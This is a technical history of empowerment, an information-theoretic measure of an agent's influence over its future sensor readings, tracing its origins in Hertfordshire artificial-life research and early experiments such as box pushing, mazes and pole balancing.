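# A history of empowerment research, from artificial life to AI safety

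## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. The agent can be any system that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, or a program in a simulated world. If none of its actions affect what it senses, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment rises with the variety of futures that the agent can reliably bring about and tell apart. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general drive for adaptive behaviour that requires neither a task nor a designer's list of good and bad situations. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers adopted it, followed later by AI safety researchers concerned with how much influence machines should have and how people can keep theirs.

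### The perception-action loop

An agent senses the world, acts on it, and then senses the changed world. Researchers call this cycle the perception-action loop. The usual model divides time into steps. At each step the agent has a sensor reading S and takes an action A. The action and the current state of the world determine the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and the next state determines the next reading. The agent's actions therefore affect its future sensor readings only through the outside world.

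Empowerment counts only the influence an agent has on what its own sensors later detect. When someone presses a light switch and the bulb works, the press changes what they see a moment later. If the bulb is dead, or if it works but the person is blindfolded, the press changes nothing they see, so empowerment treats the two cases alike. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the measure as a combination of two notions from control theory, controllability (influence on a system) and observability (what the sensors reveal about it).

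### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

To put a number on this influence, empowerment borrows from the theory of communication that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

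Knowing one thing often reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between a fair coin toss Y and a truthful report X of it is 1 bit, and it would be zero if X were independent of the toss. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X.

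A channel, in Shannon's sense, is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities p(y|x), such as a telephone line or a disk drive. How much information crosses a channel depends partly on the sender. Someone who transmits the same symbol all day conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all the ways in which the sender might distribute the inputs:

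C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Capacity depends only on the channel. MacKay (2003) explains in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that it is the highest rate at which anyone can communicate over the channel with an arbitrarily small probability of error.

### The definition

Empowerment applies this to an agent and its own future. The agent's next n actions play the part of the transmitted message, and what it senses after the last of them plays the part of the received signal. Writing A for the whole sequence of n actions and S for the sensor reading n steps later, n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from A to S:

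E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

or, written out,

E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / Σ p(a′) p(s|a′) ]

where the outer sum runs over all action sequences a and readings s, and the sum in the denominator over all sequences a′. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after one particular sequence with how likely it is on average. When the two are equal for every sequence, the logarithm is zero and so is E. The number n is the horizon.

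E takes a maximum over action distributions because it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. An agent that always sits still has zero mutual information between its actions and its later readings, since its actions never vary, even though it may be able to reach many things around it. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle at hand, because of what it would let them do. The distribution p(a) that attains the maximum therefore does not describe the agent's behaviour. An agent that seeks high empowerment uses p(a) to evaluate a situation and may then act quite differently.

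The channel must also be causal. That is, the probabilities p(s|a) have to describe what follows when the agent sets its actions independently of the circumstances that would normally prompt them. For example, if someone opens an umbrella whenever clouds gather, open umbrellas and wet streets will have positive mutual information. But opening or closing the umbrella doesn't affect whether the streets are wet, so this correlation contributes nothing to E.

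Empowerment also depends on the state of the world and on what the agent knows about that state. Suppose the left button in one room turns on a red lamp and the right button a green one, while a second room is wired the other way round. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it has no idea, each button gives red or green with equal probability, and its empowerment is zero. Most papers compute E separately for each state, which yields a map of better and worse places to be.

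### Worlds without noise

Where every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the calculation reduces to counting. Nothing remains uncertain about S once A is known, so H(S|A) = 0 and mutual information equals H(S). Entropy over N outcomes is greatest when all are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by spreading its choices evenly across the outcomes. Hence

E = log₂ N

with N the number of different sensor readings that the agent can produce.

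Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment, E, for an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor gives its exact position. After n steps it can be in any cell at most n moves away. There are 4k cells exactly k moves away, so it can reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and E = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

| Horizon n | Action sequences | Reachable cells | E in bits |
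|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

The 3,125 sequences of five actions lead to only 61 cells, and sequences that end in the same cell count once. If the agent could not stay still, it could reach only 36 cells in exactly five moves, which gives 5.17 bits. If it had all five actions but sensed only its column, it could distinguish 11 outcomes, which gives 3.46 bits.

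Empowerment can miss differences between places if the horizon is too short or too long. Salge and colleagues point out that with n = 1, an agent shut in a room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a long horizon, such as 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, an agent can get from any cell to any other, so E is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, in every cell. Useful horizons lie between these extremes, and the definition gives no rule for finding them.

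### Noise, and actions that do the same thing

Suppose now that an agent has two actions, each meant to produce its own sensor reading, and that the reading comes out wrong 10% of the time. This is the standard noisy channel of the textbooks, the binary symmetric channel, and MacKay gives its capacity as one bit minus the entropy of the error:

E = 1 − [0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

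Without the noise, the agent's empowerment would be one bit. An error rate of one in ten reduces it by nearly half, and an error rate of one in two reduces it to zero, because the reading is then independent of the action. Raising 2 to the power E gives the effective number of options, which is about 1.4 at an error rate of one in ten, compared with 2 without noise.

In that example the agent does best by using both actions equally often, so taking the maximum changes nothing, but often it makes a large difference. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes a state with 100 available actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last to another. If the agent picks its actions uniformly at random, the unusual outcome occurs once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (units based on natural logarithms,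 with 1 nat about 1.44 bits). That is nearly the same as in a state where all 100 actions are equivalent. Capacity is log 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit, which reflects the agent's ability to choose between two outcomes. The maximising distribution gives half the probability to the action with the unusual outcome and splits the other half among the remaining 99.

Long horizons widen the gap between the values for uniform choice and the maximised values. Jung and colleagues also compute E for a small world of three states and two actions. One state is a trap where every action leads to the same result, so E is zero at any horizon. In a neighbouring state the two actions have different outcomes, and the effective number of options is 2. Over five steps the agent has 32 possible sequences, many of which end in the trap. With uniform choice the effective number drops to 1.14, while the maximised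 value stays at 2. A longer horizon does not always raise E. In the remaining state, where outcomes overlap, the effective number is 1.71 after one step, 2.17 after two and 2.02 after five.

### Finding the maximum

In a noisy world, the best distribution over action sequences cannot be found by counting. The standard tool is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, an iterative procedure that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence equal probability. For each sequence, it computes how much the resulting distribution of readings differs from the average distribution over all sequences. It then multiplies the sequence's probability by the exponential of that difference, which gives distinctive sequences more weight, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It repeats these steps until the estimate of capacity barely changes.

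In the case of the 100 actions, the procedure starts by giving every action a probability of 0.01. The odd action's outcome has an average probability of 0.01, so its difference is log 100, and its new weight is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The other 99 actions share an outcome with an average probability of 0.99, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.99, and these weights also add up to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has probability one half, which is the final answer. The procedure always takes one pass in a world without noise, but generally takes more in a noisy one.

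Computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by five. Worlds with continuous states add integrals that need approximation. Much of the later technical work on empowerment aims to reduce this computation.

Empowerment as defined above makes a nearly universal simplification. It is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all n actions in advance and looks only at the end. Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent senses along the way, and it can be larger. For example, suppose an agent is on a line. In the first step, a gust moves it one cell left or right with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, it moves one cell in the direction it chooses. If it must choose beforehand, half the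 time it ends where it started, which could happen with either choice, so E is 0.5 bits. If it can first sense where the gust has left it, it can choose either to return to the start or to move further away. These two rules never lead to the same cell, so E is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues note that most existing work used the open-loop version. They expected the difference to be small in most scenarios and the closed-loop version to require far more computation.

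### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the later history takes place in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the environment as everything outside the agent, and rewards as the numerical values that the agent tries to maximise over time. The mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, list its components: the times at which the agent decides, the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the rewards. A transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action.

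A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step is worth 0.81 now. The optimal value of a state, V∗(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors, here with r(s, a) for the expected reward of taking action a in state s:

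V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V∗(s′) ]

V∗ and E both assign a number to each state, and both involve a maximum over what the agent might do. V∗ depends on the rewards, so a new reward function on the same grid gives new values. E depends on the transition probabilities, the sensors and a horizon, but not on any reward. Researchers therefore class it as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that an agent can compute from its own interaction with the world. An optimal policy also responds to every new state, whereas the usual open-loop E assumes that the agent commits to a sequence of actions at the start.

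## How the measure arose from artificial-life research, 2004–2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv worked in the Adaptive Systems Research Group at Hertfordshire's School of Computer Science. Researchers in their field, artificial life, study living things by building simplified versions of them, often simulated creatures that a program breeds over many generations. The program scores every creature with a fitness function, keeps the highest scorers, copies them with random changes and repeats. The experimenter has to write the fitness function, which usually suits one task and one kind of body. A score for finding food doesn't help breed creatures that balance, and a creature with different sensors may need a new score even for finding food.

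Animals have nobody to write such a function for them, and the three researchers doubted that natural selection alone could make up for its absence. One wrong action can kill an animal, so it cannot try everything and learn from the results. Populations are also finite and often small. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), the first of their two papers on the measure that year, they judged that feedback through death was hardly sufficient to explain how well animals cope. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv made the same point in terms of search in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008): an individual or a population can attempt only a small fraction of the possible behaviours.

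They conjectured that something fills the gap between these rare verdicts, and proposed a utility function, which scores situations as better or worse. It would be local, so an organism could evaluate its present situation without a long history or knowledge of the whole world. It would also be universal, with one definition for all species, whatever their bodies. Such a function could help individuals survive, and it could speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, a map on which each place is a possible design and the height of the ground is its reproductive success. A search by small random changes makes no progress on a flat plain with a few sharp peaks, but it climbs a slope steadily.

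Pain already works a little like this. As Salge and colleagues observe, an animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out how burns would affect its chances of survival. Pain stands in for a calculation the animal could not perform, but it covers only bodily damage. Klyubin and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a general drive might guide behaviour where no specific drive yet exists, and that evolution might later turn the useful cases into specialised drives.

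### Homeostasis, Othello and Gibson

The obvious precedent was homeostasis, the ability of an organism to hold quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within a safe range. Both 2005 papers take the idea from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a founding text in the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Homeostasis gives an organism immediate local guidance, since it can tell at any moment whether its temperature is moving the wrong way. Although the mechanism is general, evolution has to determine which quantities matter and how to regulate them for each group of animals.

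The idea for a more general quantity came from the board game Othello, in which players fill a board with discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them. All else being equal, strong players prefer positions with more mobility, meaning more available moves. Klyubin and colleagues thought that many seemingly unrelated goods were like mobility. A bacterium surrounded by sugar will live longer and can reach more places to reproduce. High rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. None of these goods could serve as a universal utility, because each belongs to one kind of creature, but all three increase the number of available options.

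Counting moves is a poor way to count options outside a board game, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. It can also be hard to decide when two results differ. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The answer depends on whether the result is only the page showing at the end or also includes the feeling and sight of the moving hand.

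To settle such cases, Klyubin and colleagues turned to the psychologist James J. Gibson. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson argued that animals normally see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do there, rather than as geometry and Newtonian mechanics. From this they took the rule that an agent's control includes only the effects it perceives. For example, if a patient can make a neuron fire but only the neurosurgeon ever notices, the firing does not count as part of the patient's control.

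Gibson would probably have disliked their next step, measuring this control in Shannon's bits. He had written that the information available to perception cannot be defined and measured as Shannon's can, because the world does not speak to the observer. Klyubin and colleagues replied that Shannon's mathematics does not require a speaker with intentions, and they pointed to work on control by Ashby and others that had already used it without one. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a later Hertfordshire thesis, Capdepuy (2010) adds that an agent can be both sender and receiver even if the environment sends no messages. The agent's present actions are the message, its later perceptions are the reception, and the environment is only the channel between them. This seems the better reply, because it describes what empowerment measures and leaves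 Gibson's claim about the environment intact.

### Control as a channel

Ashby also proposed the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many states as the system it has to keep stable. A heating system that can only switch on and off, for example, cannot correct for a hot day. Capdepuy notes that the law has exceptions, since some systems lose variety by themselves. He traces its influence to the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd, who expressed limits on control in terms of information theory.

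Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, published in 2004, treat a controller as an "actuation channel" that takes a system from an initial state X to a final state. Control means reducing the entropy of that state, for instance by bringing a system that might be anywhere to one known place. Their main result compares open-loop control with closed-loop control, in which the controller first measures the system and so obtains a reading C. Writing ΔH for the entropy that the controller removes,

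ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, at best) + I(X; C)

Each bit of information from the measurement therefore adds at most one bit of control. In one of their examples, a controller can either leave a binary digit alone or flip it. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it blindly leaves it just as uncertain, so the open-loop reduction in entropy is zero. A controller that can see the digit flips every 1, so the digit always ends as 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

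Klyubin and colleagues at Hertfordshire adopted the name "actuation channel" and the treatment of control as communication from Touchette and Lloyd. Touchette and Lloyd had modelled a single step, in which a controller acts on a system and the process ends. The Hertfordshire researchers wanted to follow information around the whole perception-action loop for any number of steps. In empowerment, they also made the action the channel's input, whereas Touchette and Lloyd had used the system's state as the input and the controller's setting to select the channel.

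### Two experiments with injected information, 2004

Before it developed a measure of influence, the group studied sensor evolution, or how creatures come to have senses that pick up the information they need. In its two 2004 papers, it investigated how much information an agent could capture, store and recover.

Both used the same simulated world, an endless square grid with a signal source at the centre. The signal weakens with the square of the distance from the source. The agent's sensor indicates only which of the four neighbouring cells has the strongest signal, choosing at random if there is a tie. At each step, the agent moves to one of those cells. Its controller is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that serve as its memory. The current sensor reading and state together determine the next action and state.

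In the first experiment of *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed the agent at random in a 5 × 5 square of cells around the source and let it run for five steps. They scored the controller by the mutual information between the starting position and the final state of its memory, which measures how well the starting position can be inferred from that memory. They evolved one population that always had to move towards the stronger signal and another that could move freely. The unconstrained controllers scored clearly higher. An agent's movements determine what it senses, so a controller free to choose its route can obtain more informative readings.

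They repeated the experiment in a square of 11 × 11 cells, with fifteen steps, to see what the memory states represented. Some controllers had divided the square into regions, with one state for each region. The best eight-state controller among those that had to follow the signal encoded separate features of the starting cell, such as whether it lay in the northern or southern half and which colour it would have on a chessboard. The score rewarded only the amount of information and did not specify any coordinates.

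In the second paper, *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv moved the information out of the agent. They studied stigmergy, the indirect communication by which ants, for example, coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. An agent started at the source with its memory in a random state. After fifteen steps they erased the memory, and after fifteen more they measured how much the new memory state revealed about the original one. Evolved controllers could recover information erased from memory. Because the environment never changed, the agent could not leave marks in it. Instead, it stored the information in its own position by walking to a place that depended on the original state, then read the signal there after the erasure. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to a person choosing which room to sleep in as a reminder of what to do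 the next day.

In a second version, a sender had to inform a receiver through a box it could push. The box emitted its own signal, which the agents' sensors added to the source's. After fifteen steps the experimenters replaced the sender with the receiver, so only the box's position could carry a message. Most successful pairs used the same code, in which the sender either left the box in place or pushed it north, south, east or west. When the sender started at a random place, no pair transmitted more than 1 bit. Pairs did better when the sender always started at the source, presumably because it did not first have to work out where it was. Receivers occasionally also picked up some information about where the sender had started, which the sender had no reason to transmit.

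Both papers relied on a technique that the researchers called "injecting" information, which means setting one part of a system at random, independently of everything else. Anything that later correlates with that part must have been influenced by it, directly or through a chain of causes. The researchers could then trace how information moved through the system.

### From injection to empowerment

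The 2004 scores had a defect, which the researchers acknowledged at the end of the first paper. Only an experimenter could calculate them, because the mutual information between memory and starting position depends on the real starting position, which the agent does not know. A robot that had to keep adapting by itself would need an objective it could evaluate from information on board. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that they were working on this and had reason to think the answer would be simple in information-theoretic terms.

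Two changes led to empowerment. The researchers injected information through the agent's actions instead of its starting position or memory, and they looked for that information in the agent's later sensor readings. An agent has access to both its actions and its sensor readings, so if it also knows how its actions affect those readings, it can in principle do the whole calculation without an outside observer.

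They also removed the controller from the measure. In 2004 the score depended on how one particular controller behaved. For the 2005 definition they imagined an agent with "free will", which can choose any sequence of actions regardless of its circumstances. They defined the measure as the most information this agent could inject, which is the channel capacity from the previous section. *Keep Your Options Open* describes the result as a property of the "empty shell" that remains when one removes the controller from the agent's body. Research on the evolved controllers continued separately, and *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) returned to them at length.

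### Evolving a body

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better place or by acquiring a better body, and the first of the 2005 papers deals with bodies. The researchers expected sensors and actuators (the parts an agent acts with, such as legs) to adapt to each other if evolution favoured empowerment. Suppose an animal lives where there is no light and is scored on its empowerment minus a penalty for its senses. Its eyes never register any effect of its actions, so the score favours losing them. If the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, the score favours keeping both the eyes and the flash. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that this holds whether or not flashing in the dark is useful in any ordinary sense. This is awkward for a measure meant to stand in for survival, because it gives control over something trivial the same credit as control over something vital.

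The experiments used the same signal field as those of 2004. The sensor was now a set of up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions relative to the agent, anywhere in a square of 21 × 21 cells around it. Its reading was the identity of the point where the signal was strongest, so a sensor with 20 points could carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. The agent could stay where it was or move to one of four neighbouring cells. The researchers evolved sensors to maximise 4-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point. They did this separately for six starting cells, with at least ten runs of 1,000 generations for each.

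In the companion experiment they fixed the sensor and evolved the actuator. The sensor had 16 possible readings, each a rough compass bearing to the source, which limits E to 4 bits. An actuator could have up to ten actions, each moving the agent at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The best results were as follows, with the source at (0, 0).

| Starting cell | E with evolved sensor (bits) | E with evolved actuator (bits) |
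|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

The evolved sensors were of two types. At the three starting cells nearest the source, they registered the agent's displacement from the source. For an agent starting at (10, 0), the sampling points clustered at the far left of the square, about ten cells away, where the source was. As the agent moves, a different point in the cluster becomes the closest to the source, so the reading indicates how far the agent has moved and in which direction. At the three distant cells, the sensors registered only the bearing to the source, because the sampling points reach only ten cells from the agent. An agent that starts 20 cells to the right of the source is still 16 cells to the right of it after four steps, so no point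 can land on the source, and the strongest reading comes from whichever point is nearest.

The value at (10, 10) is log₂ 15 because an agent there can reach 41 cells in four steps, and from exactly 15 of them the source falls inside the square that the sensor may cover. At (0, 0) and (10, 0), evolution reached the sensor's maximum of 4.32 bits. Many layouts did equally well there, so repeated runs gave different clusters with the same score. At the other four cells, repeated runs gave almost the same layout.

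Near the source, four actions are enough to produce any of the 16 readings at will. An agent that starts 20 cells to the right cannot reach the other side of the source, because four steps of up to four cells cover at most 16 cells. It can produce at most seven readings, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 bits. More actions would not help, and the small penalty in the score removes them. The evolved actuators at such places had only two or three actions, which moved the agent around the right half of the world. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, E reached 4 bits at all six places with four actions.

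These experiments show that empowerment can work as a fitness function, and that the bodies it favours depend sensibly on the agent's environment. They don't show whether natural selection favours such bodies, because the program selected for empowerment itself and so was bound to produce high empowerment. Salge and colleagues later suggested testing the biological claim by breeding creatures for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises as a by-product.

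### The box and the maze

The second paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, keeps the agent's body the same and compares its empowerment in different places. On the grid from the previous section, the agent's 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, in every cell. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and map empowerment around it in four cases.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
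|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
| Agent does not sense it | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box is an obstacle, so E falls slightly as the agent gets closer to it. An agent right beside the box can reach 58 cells instead of 61, because it cannot enter the box's cell and the detour puts the two farthest cells directly behind the box out of range. Sensing the box's position does not change E, because the agent cannot move the box.

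With a pushable box the map reverses. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but if it can sense where the box is, reaching a cell after pushing the box is a different outcome from reaching it after walking round the box. From the best starting cells it can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent cannot sense the box, the map is flat, because its own movement is the same as in an empty world.

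The researchers stress that they built nothing about boxes into the measure. They calculated E the same way each time, and the results differed because the simulated worlds differed. This is an advantage over a hand-written score, which would have needed one term for obstacles and another for tools. The table also shows how much still depends on the designer's choice of what the agent senses. A pushable box attracts an agent that senses the box's position, but an agent that doesn't is indifferent to it. Designers now do part of the work that used to go into the fitness function by choosing the sensors and horizon. An animal's body already determines its sensors and horizon, which is why the argument is stronger in biology than in engineering.

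The maze has 10 × 10 cells with walls between some of them, and the agent senses its exact position. Because there is no noise, E is again the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Over one step, E ranges from 1 bit, where the agent can only stay put or go one way, to 2.32 bits at open junctions. Over ten steps, it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which corresponds to about 23 to 85 reachable cells.

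Klyubin and colleagues compare these values with a standard navigation measure, the average length of the shortest path from a cell to all the others. This average ranges from roughly 6 to 16 moves across the maze, and 10-step empowerment falls as it increases. The two quantities are bound to be related in a world without noise, because empowerment there depends on the number of cells within ten moves, while the navigation measure averages the distances to all cells. The comparison is therefore more useful as a check that empowerment behaves reasonably than as evidence for a principle of animal behaviour.

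No simulated creature in either 2005 paper used its empowerment to choose where to go, and none had to eat or avoid being eaten. In the box and maze worlds, the researchers calculated a value for every cell. In the signal field, they bred bodies and calculated what those bodies could do. The papers therefore could not test the central hypothesis that creatures guided by such a measure survive better and that evolution proceeds faster with it. They also did not test the researchers' further suggestion that seeking empowerment might reduce to familiar behaviours such as homeostasis, avoidance or phototaxis (movement towards light). The worlds were small enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly, whereas an animal or a robot would have to learn how its senses respond to its actions before it could estimate its empowerment.

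### "Keep your options open"

Both papers summarize the proposal in the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open." As the slogan's first words and the second paper's title indicate, empowerment was meant to guide an agent that has no more pressing reason to prefer one situation to another. In 2008 the researchers similarly described it as a source of preferences where strong inborn drives are absent.

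*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* also treats the pursuit of power as good sense. Klyubin and colleagues observe that animals strive for domination and control, and that people and even states strive for money, power and control. For anyone who doesn't know what to do, they call it a good rule of thumb to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". They mean this to explain why such striving is adaptive. On this view, status and wealth are worth having because they keep many futures available, whichever one a person later wants.

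Neither paper considers how one agent's empowerment might harm another. The question could not have come up in the experiments, which each have only one agent, but it does arise in the examples. A chimpanzee can rise in rank only if others fall, and the wider choice of mates that comes with high rank leaves less choice for the rest of the group. One of the papers mentions better senses and limbs as an advantage for predators, but they also make prey easier to catch.

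The second paper considers a predator only in a thought experiment. If something in the maze were hunting the agent, the researchers note, the average distance to other cells would be a poor guide to good places, whereas empowerment could take the danger into account. A footnote explains that if one assumes all the agent's actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten it, its empowerment drops to zero. Places from which the agent is likely to be caught then have low empowerment, without any separate penalty for dying. Salge and colleagues later generalised this, equating zero empowerment with death and describing the avoidance of death as a natural consequence of seeking empowerment. But zero empowerment does not always mean death, since an animal under anaesthetic also has none if the horizon ends before it wakes.

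## Empowerment as a principle of behaviour for animals and robots, 2006–2014

A simple rule lets an agent use its empowerment, E, to decide where to go, as none did in the 2005 papers. The agent considers each action available now, works out which state would follow, computes the E of that state, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. Researchers call the rule greedy because the agent compares only its immediate next states and plans no route beyond them. If an action may lead to several states s′, the agent averages over them:

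expected E after action a = Σ p(s′|a) E(s′)

Empowerment ranks states without prescribing how to reach them, as Klyubin and colleagues stress, so the greedy rule they applied in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) is an addition to the measure. Salge and colleagues describe a weakness of combining the two. In a maze, a greedy agent moves to cells with higher empowerment until no neighbouring cell has more, then stays there, even if a cell further on has much higher empowerment.

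### Why the pole stays up

Control engineers have long used pole-balancing as a test problem. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the controller has to push the cart so that the pole doesn't fall. Normally the designer states this goal, for example by rewarding an upright pole. In the 2008 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues specified only the physics, the actions, the sensor and the horizon. The pole was one metre long and weighed a tenth as much as the cart. At each step the agent had to push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The researchers computed 10-step empowerment, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of pushes. The sensor reading was the pole's angle after the tenth push, sorted into 101 equal bins.

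With the pole upright and at rest, different sequences of pushes leave it at many different angles, so the agent can produce many different readings and E is high. If the pole leans some way to the right, gravity pulls it further over whatever the agent does. The pushes can still speed up or slow down the fall, but the final angles are closer together and E is lower. Beyond a critical angle, the force is too weak to change the reading, so all 1,024 sequences end with the same one and E drops abruptly to zero.

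The greedy rule balances the pole by acting on these differences. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right. Pushing the cart right moves the hinge back under the pole and reduces the lean, while pushing it left increases the lean. The push to the right leads to a state with higher E, so the agent chooses it. The same comparison at the next step corrects any remaining lean, and the pole stays up. The agent looks at most eleven steps ahead, one for the action and ten for the empowerment that follows, and the calculation has no term for keeping the pole upright.

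E is about 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back than when it is upright and at rest, because the pushes can then produce slightly more outcomes. An experimenter can place the system in such a state, but the agent cannot reach one by its own pushes and keep returning to it. The balancing therefore results from both the values of E and the limits on which states the agent can reach.

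The balancing also depends on the choice of sensor. If the agent had sensed only the cart's position, it could presumably have moved the cart almost as freely with the pole lying flat, and would have had little reason to keep the pole up. Empowerment also doesn't suit every goal. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the pole to drop to the right, which empowerment would never bring about. They reply that an agent with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right if that turns out to be wanted, while an agent with a fallen pole cannot raise it again. They claim only that a highly empowered state is a good one to be in while the goal is still unknown.

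### What the agent knows about its situation

To compare states, an agent has to know which state it is in. The 2008 paper distinguishes two cases. Context-free empowerment is the E of an agent that cannot tell its situations apart and must work with the average effect of each action. Contextual empowerment is the average E of an agent that knows something about its situation, called the context K:

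E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k)

E(k) is the empowerment in context k, and p(k) is how often that context occurs. In the earlier example of two rooms with oppositely wired lamp buttons, empowerment is zero if the agent doesn't know which room it is in and 1 bit if it does. Contextual empowerment is never lower than context-free empowerment, because an agent can ignore what it knows. It is also never higher than the empowerment of an agent that knows the full state of the world.

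An agent rarely knows the full state. At most, it could use its whole history of actions and sensor readings, which soon becomes too long to store. Klyubin and colleagues proposed compressing this history into a context automaton, a machine with a few internal states that updates its state after every action and reading. A good automaton's states, used as the context, raise empowerment as far as possible above the context-free value. The agent can estimate both values from its own data, so it can look for a good automaton without a teacher.

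They tried this on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, which lay on a desk. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle, and an infrared sensor in the head then measured the distance to whatever was in front. Over a run of 1,000 actions, the experimenters placed a book in front of the robot for 100 of every 200. The book changes how tilting the head affects the distance reading, so knowing whether it is there raises empowerment. An evolutionary search then looked for the best two-state automaton. Because a short run can produce chance correlations, the score penalised any dependence between the automaton's state and the robot's actions.

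The values depended on how finely the researchers divided the angles and distances. Across these divisions, context-free empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, and empowerment given the true presence or absence of the book ranged from 0.61 to 2.15 bits. The best automata reached 0.56 to 2.15 bits. Where knowing whether the book was present raised empowerment substantially, the automata tended to capture nearly all of the gain. The robot had thus acquired an internal state that tracked the book without being told about it, because the book changed the effects of the robot's actions.

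The demonstration was small. The researchers made the book the only outside factor that could affect empowerment, and the gain from knowing about it was modest. The robot also moved its head at random, so empowerment shaped its representation of the world but not its behaviour.

### Too many action sequences

The pole-balancing result required a large computation. Small differences in the starting state matter in such a system, so the researchers considered 625 slightly different starting points for every state they evaluated. With 1,024 action sequences, that makes 640,000 outcomes per state, and their map of empowerment covers more than 90,000 states. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that empowerment is much harder to compute than other information-based drives. Most of their experiments needed a world model that they could reset to a chosen situation and rerun with different actions,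 which a real animal or robot cannot do with the world.

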